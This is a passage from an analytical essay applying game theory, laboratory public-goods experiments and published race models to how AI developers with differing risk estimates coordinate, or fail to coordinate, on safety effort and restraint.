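The experiment doesn't contradict Barrett and Dannenberg's finding about uncertain thresholds, because none of the Spanish players knew the threshold. It compared players who knew the odds of each possible threshold with players who didn't. Groups also contributed about 13.60 euros on average, more than enough for either threshold, and the instructions did not draw attention to the missing odds. Unknown odds may have a greater effect when success is harder.

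The apparent conflict with Dannenberg and colleagues' results may come from the number of rounds. The Spanish players paid once, without seeing what others did. In the German experiment, first-round contributions differed by only 1 euro between groups with known and unknown odds, and the rest of the 18-euro gap appeared in later rounds. Unknown odds may hardly affect a person's first decision but make it harder for a group to keep contributing.

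Theory does not settle the direction of the effect either. Brañas-Garza and colleagues predicted that players who plan for the worst would contribute more, because they would act as if the group needed 10 euros for certain, which would make each of them pivotal again. They found no overall sign of this in the experiment, although people who disliked risk contributed more when they did not know the odds of each threshold. A cautious developer could respond the same way, by treating the highest plausible threshold as the real one.

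### An unknown deadline

Developers also do not know how long they have before AI systems become dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested this kind of uncertainty by adding two treatments to their ten-round game. In one, the game had a one-third chance of ending after each round from the eighth onwards. In the other, it had a one-fifth chance of ending after each round from the sixth onwards. The average length was ten rounds in every treatment.

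| | Exactly 10 rounds | At least 8 rounds | At least 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the target | 8 of 12 (67%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Players in successful groups who paid exactly an equal share | 44% | 31% | 19% |

The differences in success are not significant (p = 0.50), but there were too few groups to rule out a substantial fall in success. Players contributed earlier when the deadline was uncertain, as the simulations by Abou Chakra and colleagues suggest they would, and successful groups reached the target by about the eighth round on average.

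Contributions also became more unequal. In successful groups with an uncertain deadline, players tended to give more after the others had given more in the previous round, while players with a fixed deadline did not. Some groups therefore succeeded with unequal contributions, even though all players faced the same risk. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, whose differing risk estimates would also lead them to contribute unequally. But players could respond to one another only because they saw every contribution, and a company's real safety effort is harder to observe.

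### Beliefs about the threshold

When the threshold is uncertain, players can also disagree about where it lies. One developer may think existing safety methods are almost sufficient, while another thinks the problem needs many more years of work. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on how likely a catastrophe would be without enough work.

None of these experiments shows how such differences affect total contributions. Barrett and Dannenberg came closest in 2012, when they asked players to guess the threshold and the loss before the wheel determined them. The guesses averaged about 151 and 153 chips in the two treatments with an uncertain threshold, and just over 15 euros when the loss was uncertain. On average, then, players did not underestimate the danger. But Barrett and Dannenberg did not report how much the guesses varied or how they related to contributions. Dannenberg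 and colleagues did not measure players' beliefs about the odds, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked only what players expected others to contribute.

A calculation with Barrett and Dannenberg's game suggests that uncertainty about the threshold makes disagreement about the loss more harmful. Suppose that players share the cost equally and their estimates of the loss average 15 euros. If they know the threshold, all will pay as long as the lowest estimate is at least 5.25 euros. If the threshold can lie anywhere between 145 and 155 chips, the lowest estimate must be at least 9.50 euros. The greatest relative diversity at which all players still pay therefore falls from 0.65 to 0.37.

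Disagreement about the threshold can do more damage. In the 40-euro game with a 90 per cent probability of loss, a selfish player will pay at most 36 euros. Six players who all believe the target is 120 euros can raise that amount. Suppose instead that three are sure it is 100 and three are sure it is 140. The group cannot settle on 140, because the players who think 100 is enough would cut their payments. It can still settle on 100, with the three who believe in that target paying all of it, while the others expect the effort to fail and pay nothing.

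A smaller disagreement can be worse. If three players are sure that the target is 115 euros and three are sure it is 125, nobody pays, because the three who believe it is 115 would have to raise it alone and will pay at most 108 between them. Disagreement can also help when the players would otherwise all think the target is out of reach. Six players who think the target is 220 euros pay nothing, because together they would pay at most 216. If three of them instead think it is 100 and three think it is 340, the first three can raise 100, which averts the disaster only if they are right.

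These outcomes are so stark because each player is certain of a single figure and cares only about money. A player who thought several targets possible would see some value in contributing more than the most likely one requires, and people in laboratory experiments often contribute more than selfish players would. But players who disagree about the threshold also disagree about which contribution completes the fund, while players who disagree only about the risk can still agree on that.

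## How separate safety efforts combine

The threshold games add up contributions, but safety efforts at separate companies may combine in other ways. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) compared three rules for how individual efforts produce shared protection. Protection can equal the sum of the efforts, the smallest effort (the weakest link) or the largest effort (the best shot).

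Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was Anarchia, a circular island where each landowner builds a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, however high the other stretches are. A best shot is like the search for a vaccine, where one success is enough and failed attempts add nothing.

AI safety work includes all three kinds. Payments into a common research fund add up, as do payments for an outside body that monitors AI incidents. Preventing accidents is closer to a weakest-link problem if a failure at any one company could cause the catastrophe. Published research is closer to a best shot, because every developer can use the best technique that anyone has found.

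Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort safety work in much the same way. Their example of efforts that add up is joint standards for safety assessment. Their best-shot example is breakthroughs such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), and their weakest-link example is basic safety and monitoring in every country where companies develop or use AI.

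Two developers describe their situation as something like a weakest-link problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that some of the company's safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. The argument is plausible, but it also suits both companies because it gives them a reason not to make large sacrifices alone.

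### The same average, three different results

Suppose there are two groups of five developers, and each developer invests one unit of effort for every percentage point in its risk estimate. In the first group, all five put the risk at 10 per cent. In the second, four put it at 2 per cent and one at 42, so the average is still 10.

| How efforts combine | Protection if all say 10% | Protection if four say 2% and one says 42% |
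|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50 | 50 |
| Weakest link | 10 | 2 |
| Best shot | 10 | 42 |

Disagreement leaves the sum unchanged, cuts the weakest link by four fifths and more than quadruples the best shot.

The number of developers matters too. If each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20 per cent, the lowest of three estimates averages 5 per cent and the lowest of nine averages 2 per cent. The highest averages 15 per cent among three developers and 18 per cent among nine. Adding developers therefore lowers safety in the weakest-link case and raises it in the best-shot case, even if the newcomers are no more sceptical than the rest.

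### How developers would respond to one another

These developers ignore what their rivals do. A worried developer who took rivals' investments into account would see no point in investing 42 units when the weakest link invests 2.

Such responses can be added to the earlier example, in which the danger falls gradually and each player stands to lose 10,000 euros. Under its formula, a developer acting alone would want 69.3 euros' worth of protection if it estimated the risk at 2 per cent, 230.3 at 10 per cent and 373.8 at 42 per cent. The table gives the equilibrium with the most protection under each rule, assuming that the true starting risk is 10 per cent and that everyone can afford what they want to spend.

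| How efforts combine | Total spending if all say 10% | Total spending if four say 2% and one says 42% | Remaining risk if all say 10% | Remaining risk if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 230 euros | 374 euros | 1% | 0.24% |
| Weakest link | 1,151 euros | 347 euros | 1% | 5% |
| Best shot | 230 euros | 374 euros | 1% | 0.24% |

Under the weakest-link rule, five developers who agree each spend exactly what a planner would choose for the group. When they disagree, the four sceptics each spend 69 euros and the worried developer matches them, which lowers total spending by 70 per cent. Under the sum and best-shot rules, a planner would spend 391 euros in total. The group that agrees spends far less than that, while the divided group comes close. Disagreement therefore does the most harm under the weakest-link rule, which works best when developers agree.

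Varian treats the best shot as equivalent to the sum, with only the most worried player contributing. This holds for the group in the table but not for every disagreement. In the earlier pair, who put the starting risk at 15 and 5 per cent, the sceptic might already have spent 161 euros on a safety technique. The worried developer cannot pay for a small improvement to it, and would have to spend 271 euros on a better technique of its own. That would lower its expected loss by only 200 euros, so it spends nothing. The pair can therefore end up spending only 161 euros in total, less than if they agreed, even though the worried developer never committed to paying nothing.

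The weakest-link figures assume that the players reach the best of many equilibria. Any lower level, including zero, is also an equilibrium if all five match it, because nobody gains by building a higher dyke than their neighbours. Hirshleifer expected players to reach the best equilibrium, and concluded that groups come closer to the ideal with a weakest link than with a sum. According to *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post on behavioural economics, later experiments usually ended with low effort from everyone. But *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free-riding with a weakest link and the most with a best shot.

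The order of moves may explain the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer had their players move one after another. Varian shows that this leaves only the best equilibrium of the weakest-link game, because the first player knows that the second will match any effort up to the second player's own limit. AI developers also act at different times, but they can match each other's safety efforts only when they can see them.

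Anthropic has made a conditional promise of this kind, to match or exceed its competitors' protections and delay its own models if necessary. The promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic adds that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a condition holds.

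### Between the extremes

Few real dangers depend on the smallest effort alone. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a formula for cases between the weakest link and the simple sum. It ranks efforts from smallest to largest and adds them up after multiplying each by a weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives the simple sum, and giving weight only to the smallest effort gives the weakest link. Suppose the smallest effort counts in full and each larger one counts half as much as the one before. Five developers contributing 10 units each then produce 19.4 units of protection, while four contributing 2 each and one contributing 42 produce 6.4 from the same total effort.

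Accidents at separate companies probably belong in this middle range. Suppose each company has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does nothing, and every 10 units of effort halve that chance. If all five companies invest 10 units, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 per cent. If four invest 2 and one invests 42, the total effort is the same but the chance rises to 13.4 per cent. Disagreement still does harm, because the careful company spends most of its effort on a risk that is already small and cannot reduce the risks at other companies. But it does much less harm than under a strict weakest link, and each company's effort does some good whatever the others do.

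Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls such cases "weaker-link" and finds that they have a single equilibrium, so players cannot get stuck at low effort merely because each expects the others to do little.

### When any one developer can act for all

Holding back a dangerous model is a strict weakest-link problem if a single release can do the damage. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that when several people can each take such a step alone, the group will act too often, even if all of them want only what is best for everyone, because the most optimistic member decides. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

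Suppose that N developers could each release a certain model, whose true value to the world is V. Each estimates V with an independent random error that averages zero, and releases the model if the estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. If V is negative, a developer holds back as long as its error is below −V, which has probability F(−V). All N hold back with probability F(−V)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one releases the model is

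1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

If a model has a value of −1 and developers' estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, a developer releases the model only if it overestimates the value by more than two standard deviations. Each developer therefore holds back 97.7 per cent of the time. The chance that all five developers hold back is 89 per cent, which leaves an 11 per cent chance that at least one releases the model. If the standard deviation is 1, each holds back 84.1 per cent of the time, and the chance of release rises to 58 per cent.

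| Developers able to release the model | Chance of release, standard deviation 0.5 | Chance of release, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% |
| 3 | 7% | 40% |
| 5 | 11% | 58% |
| 9 | 19% | 79% |

The developers' estimates average −1 in every case, so the harm comes entirely from the wider spread. This problem is separate from free-riding, and any profit from being first to release would make it worse.

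The calculation assumes that developers err independently, but they read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so they probably share many errors. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of release at a standard deviation of 1 would be 16 per cent, the same as for one developer. If they shared only some errors, the chance would lie between 16 and 58 per cent. However, developers who all make the same mistake cannot discover it by comparing their views.

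### Remedies, and the risk of too much caution

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to remove the group's bias. One way to follow this principle is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. In theory, perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions must agree. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that sharing helps much in practice, since people start from different assumptions and often still disagree after a full discussion.

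A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking how much it would trust its own favourable estimate if every rival had decided against release. Suppose the values of possible releases and the errors in developers' estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that four developers should then each release a model only if they estimate its value at more than 1, rather than more than zero. With this higher threshold, the chance that at least one developer releases a model worth −1 falls from 50 to 9 per cent, while the chance for a model worth +1 is still 94 per cent.

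Finally, developers can keep their own opinions but let the group decide. If the five developers with a standard deviation of 1 followed a majority vote, the chance of releasing the model worth −1 would fall from 58 to 3 per cent. American microbiologists set a precedent for restraint by agreement in 1974, when they halted research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar settled on safety guidelines in February 1975.

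A vote among developers can exclude people because of their views on risk. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people cannot take an action only because they thought it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. People who consider frontier AI too dangerous to build do not usually run companies that build it, so a majority of developers may be more optimistic than a majority of informed people.

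Mistaken caution can block a good project if it needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic member decides. The same formula applies with the sign reversed. When five developers must all agree to something worth +1 and the errors in their estimates of its value have a standard deviation of 1, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one blocks it. A joint testing programme that needed every developer's signature would face this problem, as would a pause that took effect only if all of them joined.

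The historical record is a further difficulty. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends people who acted without general consent. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most others with access presumably opposed a leak. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. They add that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse happened to push them in the right direction. This last point gives little reason to welcome the curse among AI developers, whose commercial interests already favour release.

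### Safety work that pays for itself

Safety effort, treated so far as a pure cost to the developer, can also bring in revenue, because customers will pay for a system that follows instructions and does not embarrass them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, cites business polling and research that found safety and risk have become a leading obstacle to using AI.

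Such returns make differences in risk estimates matter less. Suppose contributors in the 40-euro game earn back a share s of every euro they pay if no disaster strikes. The most a pivotal player will pay then rises from 40r to 40r/(1 − s). If s is one half, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.3 will pay up to 24 euros instead of 12. An equal share of 20 euros becomes worthwhile for anyone with an estimate of at least 0.25, down from 0.5.

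Commercial returns also set a minimum level of safety effort, whatever a developer's risk estimate. In the example with five developers, suppose that customer demand alone justifies 5 units of effort from each. The four sceptics then invest 5 units each instead of 2, so disagreement lowers the weakest link from 10 to 5 rather than to 2.

That minimum depends on who gains from the work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Each agency can buy extra safety training, which lowers its costs and helps it take customers from its rivals, so the agencies invest more than would maximise their joint profits. By Tsoy's formulas, five agencies aim for about 53 per cent more safety training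 if their services are partial substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the training halves the cost of accidents.

The supplier of the model has a weaker incentive to invest because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose that it captures half of the gain, that it must quadruple its training data to make the data twice as useful to the agencies, and that the agencies do some safety work themselves. It then invests a quarter of the amount that would maximise the industry's profits. The agencies would pay for more if they acted together, but each negotiates its own fee. Frontier developers are mostly in the supplier's position. However, Tsoy considers only everyday errors, so the analysis doesn't show how much a developer would spend to prevent a disaster.

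Governments could raise the minimum by law. In Tsoy's model, a safety requirement never lowers investment, though a very strict one may drive the supplier out of the market. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models a general-purpose producer and the specialists who adapt its technology, a weak requirement can reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to that model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition among the specialists.

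Liability could also give sceptics a reason to spend more. In the example where the danger falls gradually, a developer that puts the risk at 2 per cent wants to spend 69 euros if it expects to bear only its own loss. If it also had to compensate the other four, it would stand to lose 50,000 euros and want to spend 230, as much as a developer that put the risk at 10 per cent and faced no liability. Varian adds that when safety depends on the weakest link, making companies pay for all the harm they cause is not enough in general. Courts would have to set a standard of care and hold liable only those that fell below it.

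However, a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and it would pay nothing after a catastrophe that destroyed it. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists three main reasons why frontier companies still invest too little in safety: this "judgment proof problem", competitive pressure and slow regulation.

Developers also have more commercial reason to do some kinds of safety work than others. Reliability improvements, which Blomquist and colleagues list among the work that is hard to separate from making AI more capable, are easy to sell. Shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans are easier to separate, but customers may have less reason to pay for them. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) therefore advises governments and other public-interest funders to support specifically the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

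A best shot protects everyone only if the successful developer shares its technique, and private returns can discourage sharing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares safety advances that offer little competitive edge with the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. A developer loses little by sharing such advances, but it also has little commercial reason to produce them. If a technique does attract customers, a worried developer may fund it but keep it secret, leaving its sceptical rivals' models as dangerous as before.

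## Models of AI races

In a race, spending more on safety than rivals do also slows a developer down, and a rival may take the customers, investors or influence it was hoping for. The collective-risk game has no such effect, because a player who contributes 20 euros loses only that money. While a worried player in the game may contribute extra to cover what a sceptic withholds, a worried developer in a race may have to cut its own precautions to keep up with the sceptic.

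### Precautions and the size of a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

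Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. All teams use the same risk formula, so they share one estimate of the danger.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth just under s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore undercuts only if s is above Δ/e. The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead exceeds the enmity, and wins. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent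 chance of disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1). Neither safety level can exceed 1. The formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
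|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and two teams that learn they are nearly equal know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

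*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing capabilities raises the danger in one way and lowers it in another. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises an earlier version of that work as finding that openness usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The case for secrecy in *Racing to the Precipice* is therefore weak, and secrecy would also prevent developers from matching one another's precautions.

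### More firms, and races at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe.

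When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

A simplified example shows the reasoning. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 100. If N equal firms race, each expects 80/N − 20. That is a gain of 6.7 with three firms, nothing with four and a loss of 4 with five. But a firm that drops out while the other four continue expects to lose 20, so it stays in. (The example holds the risk fixed, whereas in the published model it rises with the number of firms.)

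Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms can put more into both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk of catastrophe in a concentrated industry. Mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public project can lower it in some circumstances.

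In this race, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety reduces the competitive pressure on its rivals, so they slow down too. By contrast, when players share a danger but don't compete, one player's larger contribution often gives the others a reason to contribute less. Neither the abstract nor the Harris School's account mentions firms that disagree about the risk.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In its model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if the loosest restrictions exceed an unknown safe limit. All players have the same estimate of where the limit might lie, but some value winning more than others.

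The players still all choose the same restrictions in any equilibrium without randomised choices. A player who is more careful than the least careful rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so this is a weakest-link problem in which the players also compete for a prize. The player who values victory most determines how strict the restrictions can be.

In one example, the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, a player 10 per cent stronger than a single rival has a 57 per cent chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe rises linearly as restrictions loosen. In the safest equilibrium, that risk is 6.7 per cent with two players and 6.1 per cent with three. The risk falls with a third player because a small gain in strength is less likely to beat several rivals than one. Unlike the firms in the 2026 model, these players have no fixed pool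 of resources to divide, which may explain why the results differ.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Firms would develop AI too fast even without a prize, because each bears only part of the harm it risks. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the prize adds to this excess speed. In the model, three labs compete while AI automates more and more of AI research. All three face the same danger, which rises with capability and speed and falls as safety knowledge accumulates.

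In the main scenario, the racing labs finish development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen development to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 per cent. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause of this gap would close over 90 per cent of it. The contest's share falls to 65 per cent when Gan averages over the two possible orders of removal, and to 44 per cent in a scenario where full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk.

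These figures are illustrative, since Gan took the speed and the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. The contest therefore has to account for whatever speed the model's other motives do not explain.

Gan compares safety spending with delay, which matters for how to measure a safety contribution. If every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the share in the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If all labs slowed down together, it would fall much further. A lab that slows down alone achieves only part of that reduction, because its rivals slow down less than it does. A worried developer could therefore spend heavily on safety research and still leave most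 of the danger in place.

### Published models with differing beliefs

Most race models give all players the same risk. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), for example, teams choose at each step whether to follow safety precautions, and the model uses a single probability of disaster if they never do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) presents a similar race for people and language models, but a company that develops unsafely endangers only its own winnings.

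In the model by Jensen and colleagues, players buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, which raises the chance of winning. Players can hold different beliefs about how much safety a given amount of computing power produces, and each knows what the others believe. The more worried player thinks it produces less.

In one model of an AI race, an outsider can help one of the players by making its computing power cheaper. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the players disagree strongly about the risk, helping the worried player is safer than helping the optimist. If they disagree less, helping the optimist can be better. When each player can cause a disaster independently, helping the worried player is not always the right choice, even if the disagreement is strong.

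Jensen and colleagues also let players differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. In many cases it is again safer to help the less worried player, because that player responds more strongly to competition. An advantage eases the pressure on that player, who then spends more on safety, while the more worried rival is reluctant to cut its own precautions even though it has fallen behind. If the more worried player gets the help instead, the less worried one cuts its precautions to catch up.

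This complicates the case for moving money to worried players, which raised total contributions when nobody was competing and more effort gradually lowered the danger. But Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, so the patterns may have exceptions. They also did not compare players who disagree with players who all share the same average belief.

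### How an optimist can set the pace

Small changes to two of the published models make that comparison possible. The calculations here are extensions, not results that the models' authors reported.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose instead that each team has its own estimate k of the chance of disaster in that case, and believes the chance falls to k(1 − s) at safety level s. When capabilities are public, the highest safety level that the follower will not undercut becomes

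Δ/e − (1 − k)/k,

where k is the follower's estimate. (The leader never needs to go below Δ, because the follower cannot reduce its safety below zero, and never goes above 1.) The leader's own estimate does not appear, because a leader of any opinion wants as much safety as it can have without losing.

With a lead of 0.4, an enmity of 0.5 and a true k of 90 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Leader's estimate | Follower's estimate | Leader's safety level | Actual chance of disaster |
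|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.69 | 28% |
| 100% | 80% | 0.55 | about 40% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 18% |

The average risk estimate is the same in each row, but safety depends on how dangerous the leader's closest challenger thinks it would be to cut corners. Disagreement lowers safety when the optimist is behind, because the worried leader has to cut its precautions to stay in front. It raises safety when the optimist is ahead, because the worried challenger is unwilling to take the risks needed to overtake.

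Polborn's model gives a less balanced result because it makes no difference who is ahead. Suppose two players have the same desire to win, and each estimates the risk as some multiple of its true size. If both are accurate, the safest equilibrium has a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one thinks the risk is half its true size and the other thinks it is one and a half times its true size, the optimist keeps loosening restrictions until the true risk is 13.3 per cent. The pessimist believes the risk is 20 per cent but matches the optimist, because holding back would only let the optimist win.

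In this version of the model, any disagreement around an accurate average raises the chance of catastrophe and can reverse Polborn's conclusion about the number of players. When all players estimate the risk accurately, the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.1 per cent with three players to about 2.8 per cent with nine. But a larger group is likely to include a more extreme optimist. If estimates are spread evenly between zero and twice the true risk, the lowest of three is typically half the true risk and the lowest of nine a fifth of it. With the lowest estimates at those values, the chance of catastrophe is about 12 per cent with three players and 14 per cent with nine.

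### Racing because one is worried

A worried developer may also decide to race because it doesn't trust anyone else to win. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. Let V be the prize, I the cost of deployment, D each player's loss from a catastrophe and π the chance that the AI is safe. In a winner-takes-all race, the player who deploys first expects

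πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe costs both players the same, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Each prefers to lead whenever πV exceeds I. If I is 10, D is 100 and π is 0.8, players deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5, although the leader expects to come out ahead only if the prize exceeds 37.5.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that, if the player waits, the rival will deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. If the player's restraint led the rival to wait as well, the player would face a smaller danger and the loss would no longer cancel. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

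A player who believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to lead, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium equals D times the difference between the two chances of success. If the player in the example gives itself an 80 per cent chance and its rival 70, the premium is 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy first for any prize, however small. Because the premium grows with D, Tan concludes that those most worried about catastrophe and about their rivals' standards have the strongest reason to race.

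Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Elon Musk, for example, presented xAI as a corrective to competitors he considered misaligned. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Musk has also indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. This is a weaker reason because it implies only that staying out would achieve nothing.

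Differing risk estimates could easily create a saviour premium, because a worried developer will expect a sceptical rival to take too few precautions. The sceptic may not feel the same urgency and may race only for the prize. A high estimate of the danger is not enough by itself, because a developer that considers every company's AI equally dangerous, including its own, has no saviour premium.

Whether the worried developer's entry reduces the danger depends on how others respond. Suppose the developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent if a rival wins and 20 per cent if it wins itself. If it has an even chance of winning, its entry lowers the overall risk from 40 to 30 per cent. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds 10 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk returns to 40 per cent. The developer's own safety spending would still count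 towards the industry's total, which could therefore rise while the danger stayed the same or grew.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A developer comparing itself with its rivals also has an incentive to believe that it is the safer one. If two rivals each claim a saviour premium over the other, at least one of them is wrong.

### When a worried leader can slow down

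In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader can take full precautions if its lead is large enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar outcome for states, in which a frontrunner that fears a catastrophe and has a high chance of winning pauses while its rival races. But such a pause uses up the lead, so its value depends on what happens when the rival catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh analyse that question in their model of two firms that choose how fast to develop. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed, and both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one is ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the danger is a constant yearly rate λ, the two firms can sustain permanent restraint only if

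λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

When λ is above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two limits, the firms may race or restrain each other, depending on what each expects the other to do. If safety knowledge is too far behind, a leader that would otherwise slow down prefers to race, because waiting for that knowledge to catch up would take too long.

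Both firms in the published model know the same λ. The conditions can be extended to firms that disagree, since each would use its own estimate to compare restraint with racing. If g is 0.5, α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the limits are 5 and 10 per cent a year. Two firms that agree on 7.5 per cent can restrain each other by threatening to race if the other does, and so can two firms with estimates of 6 and 9 per cent. If the estimates are 3 and 12 per cent, the firm with the lower estimate prefers to race whatever its rival does, so permanent restraint is impossible.

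If the worried firm is ahead, it may still slow down, because its own speed determines the danger while it leads. Once the optimistic firm catches up and keeps racing, the worried firm can no longer lower the danger by waiting, so it races too. Disagreement also cannot make the firms hold back when the average risk estimate is below 5 per cent, since both must be willing to do so. In the threshold games, by contrast, a few very worried players could sometimes contribute enough for the whole group.

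For restraint to hold, a leader must also be able to see what its rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain at intermediate levels of danger when firms can hide new capabilities for some time before deploying them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

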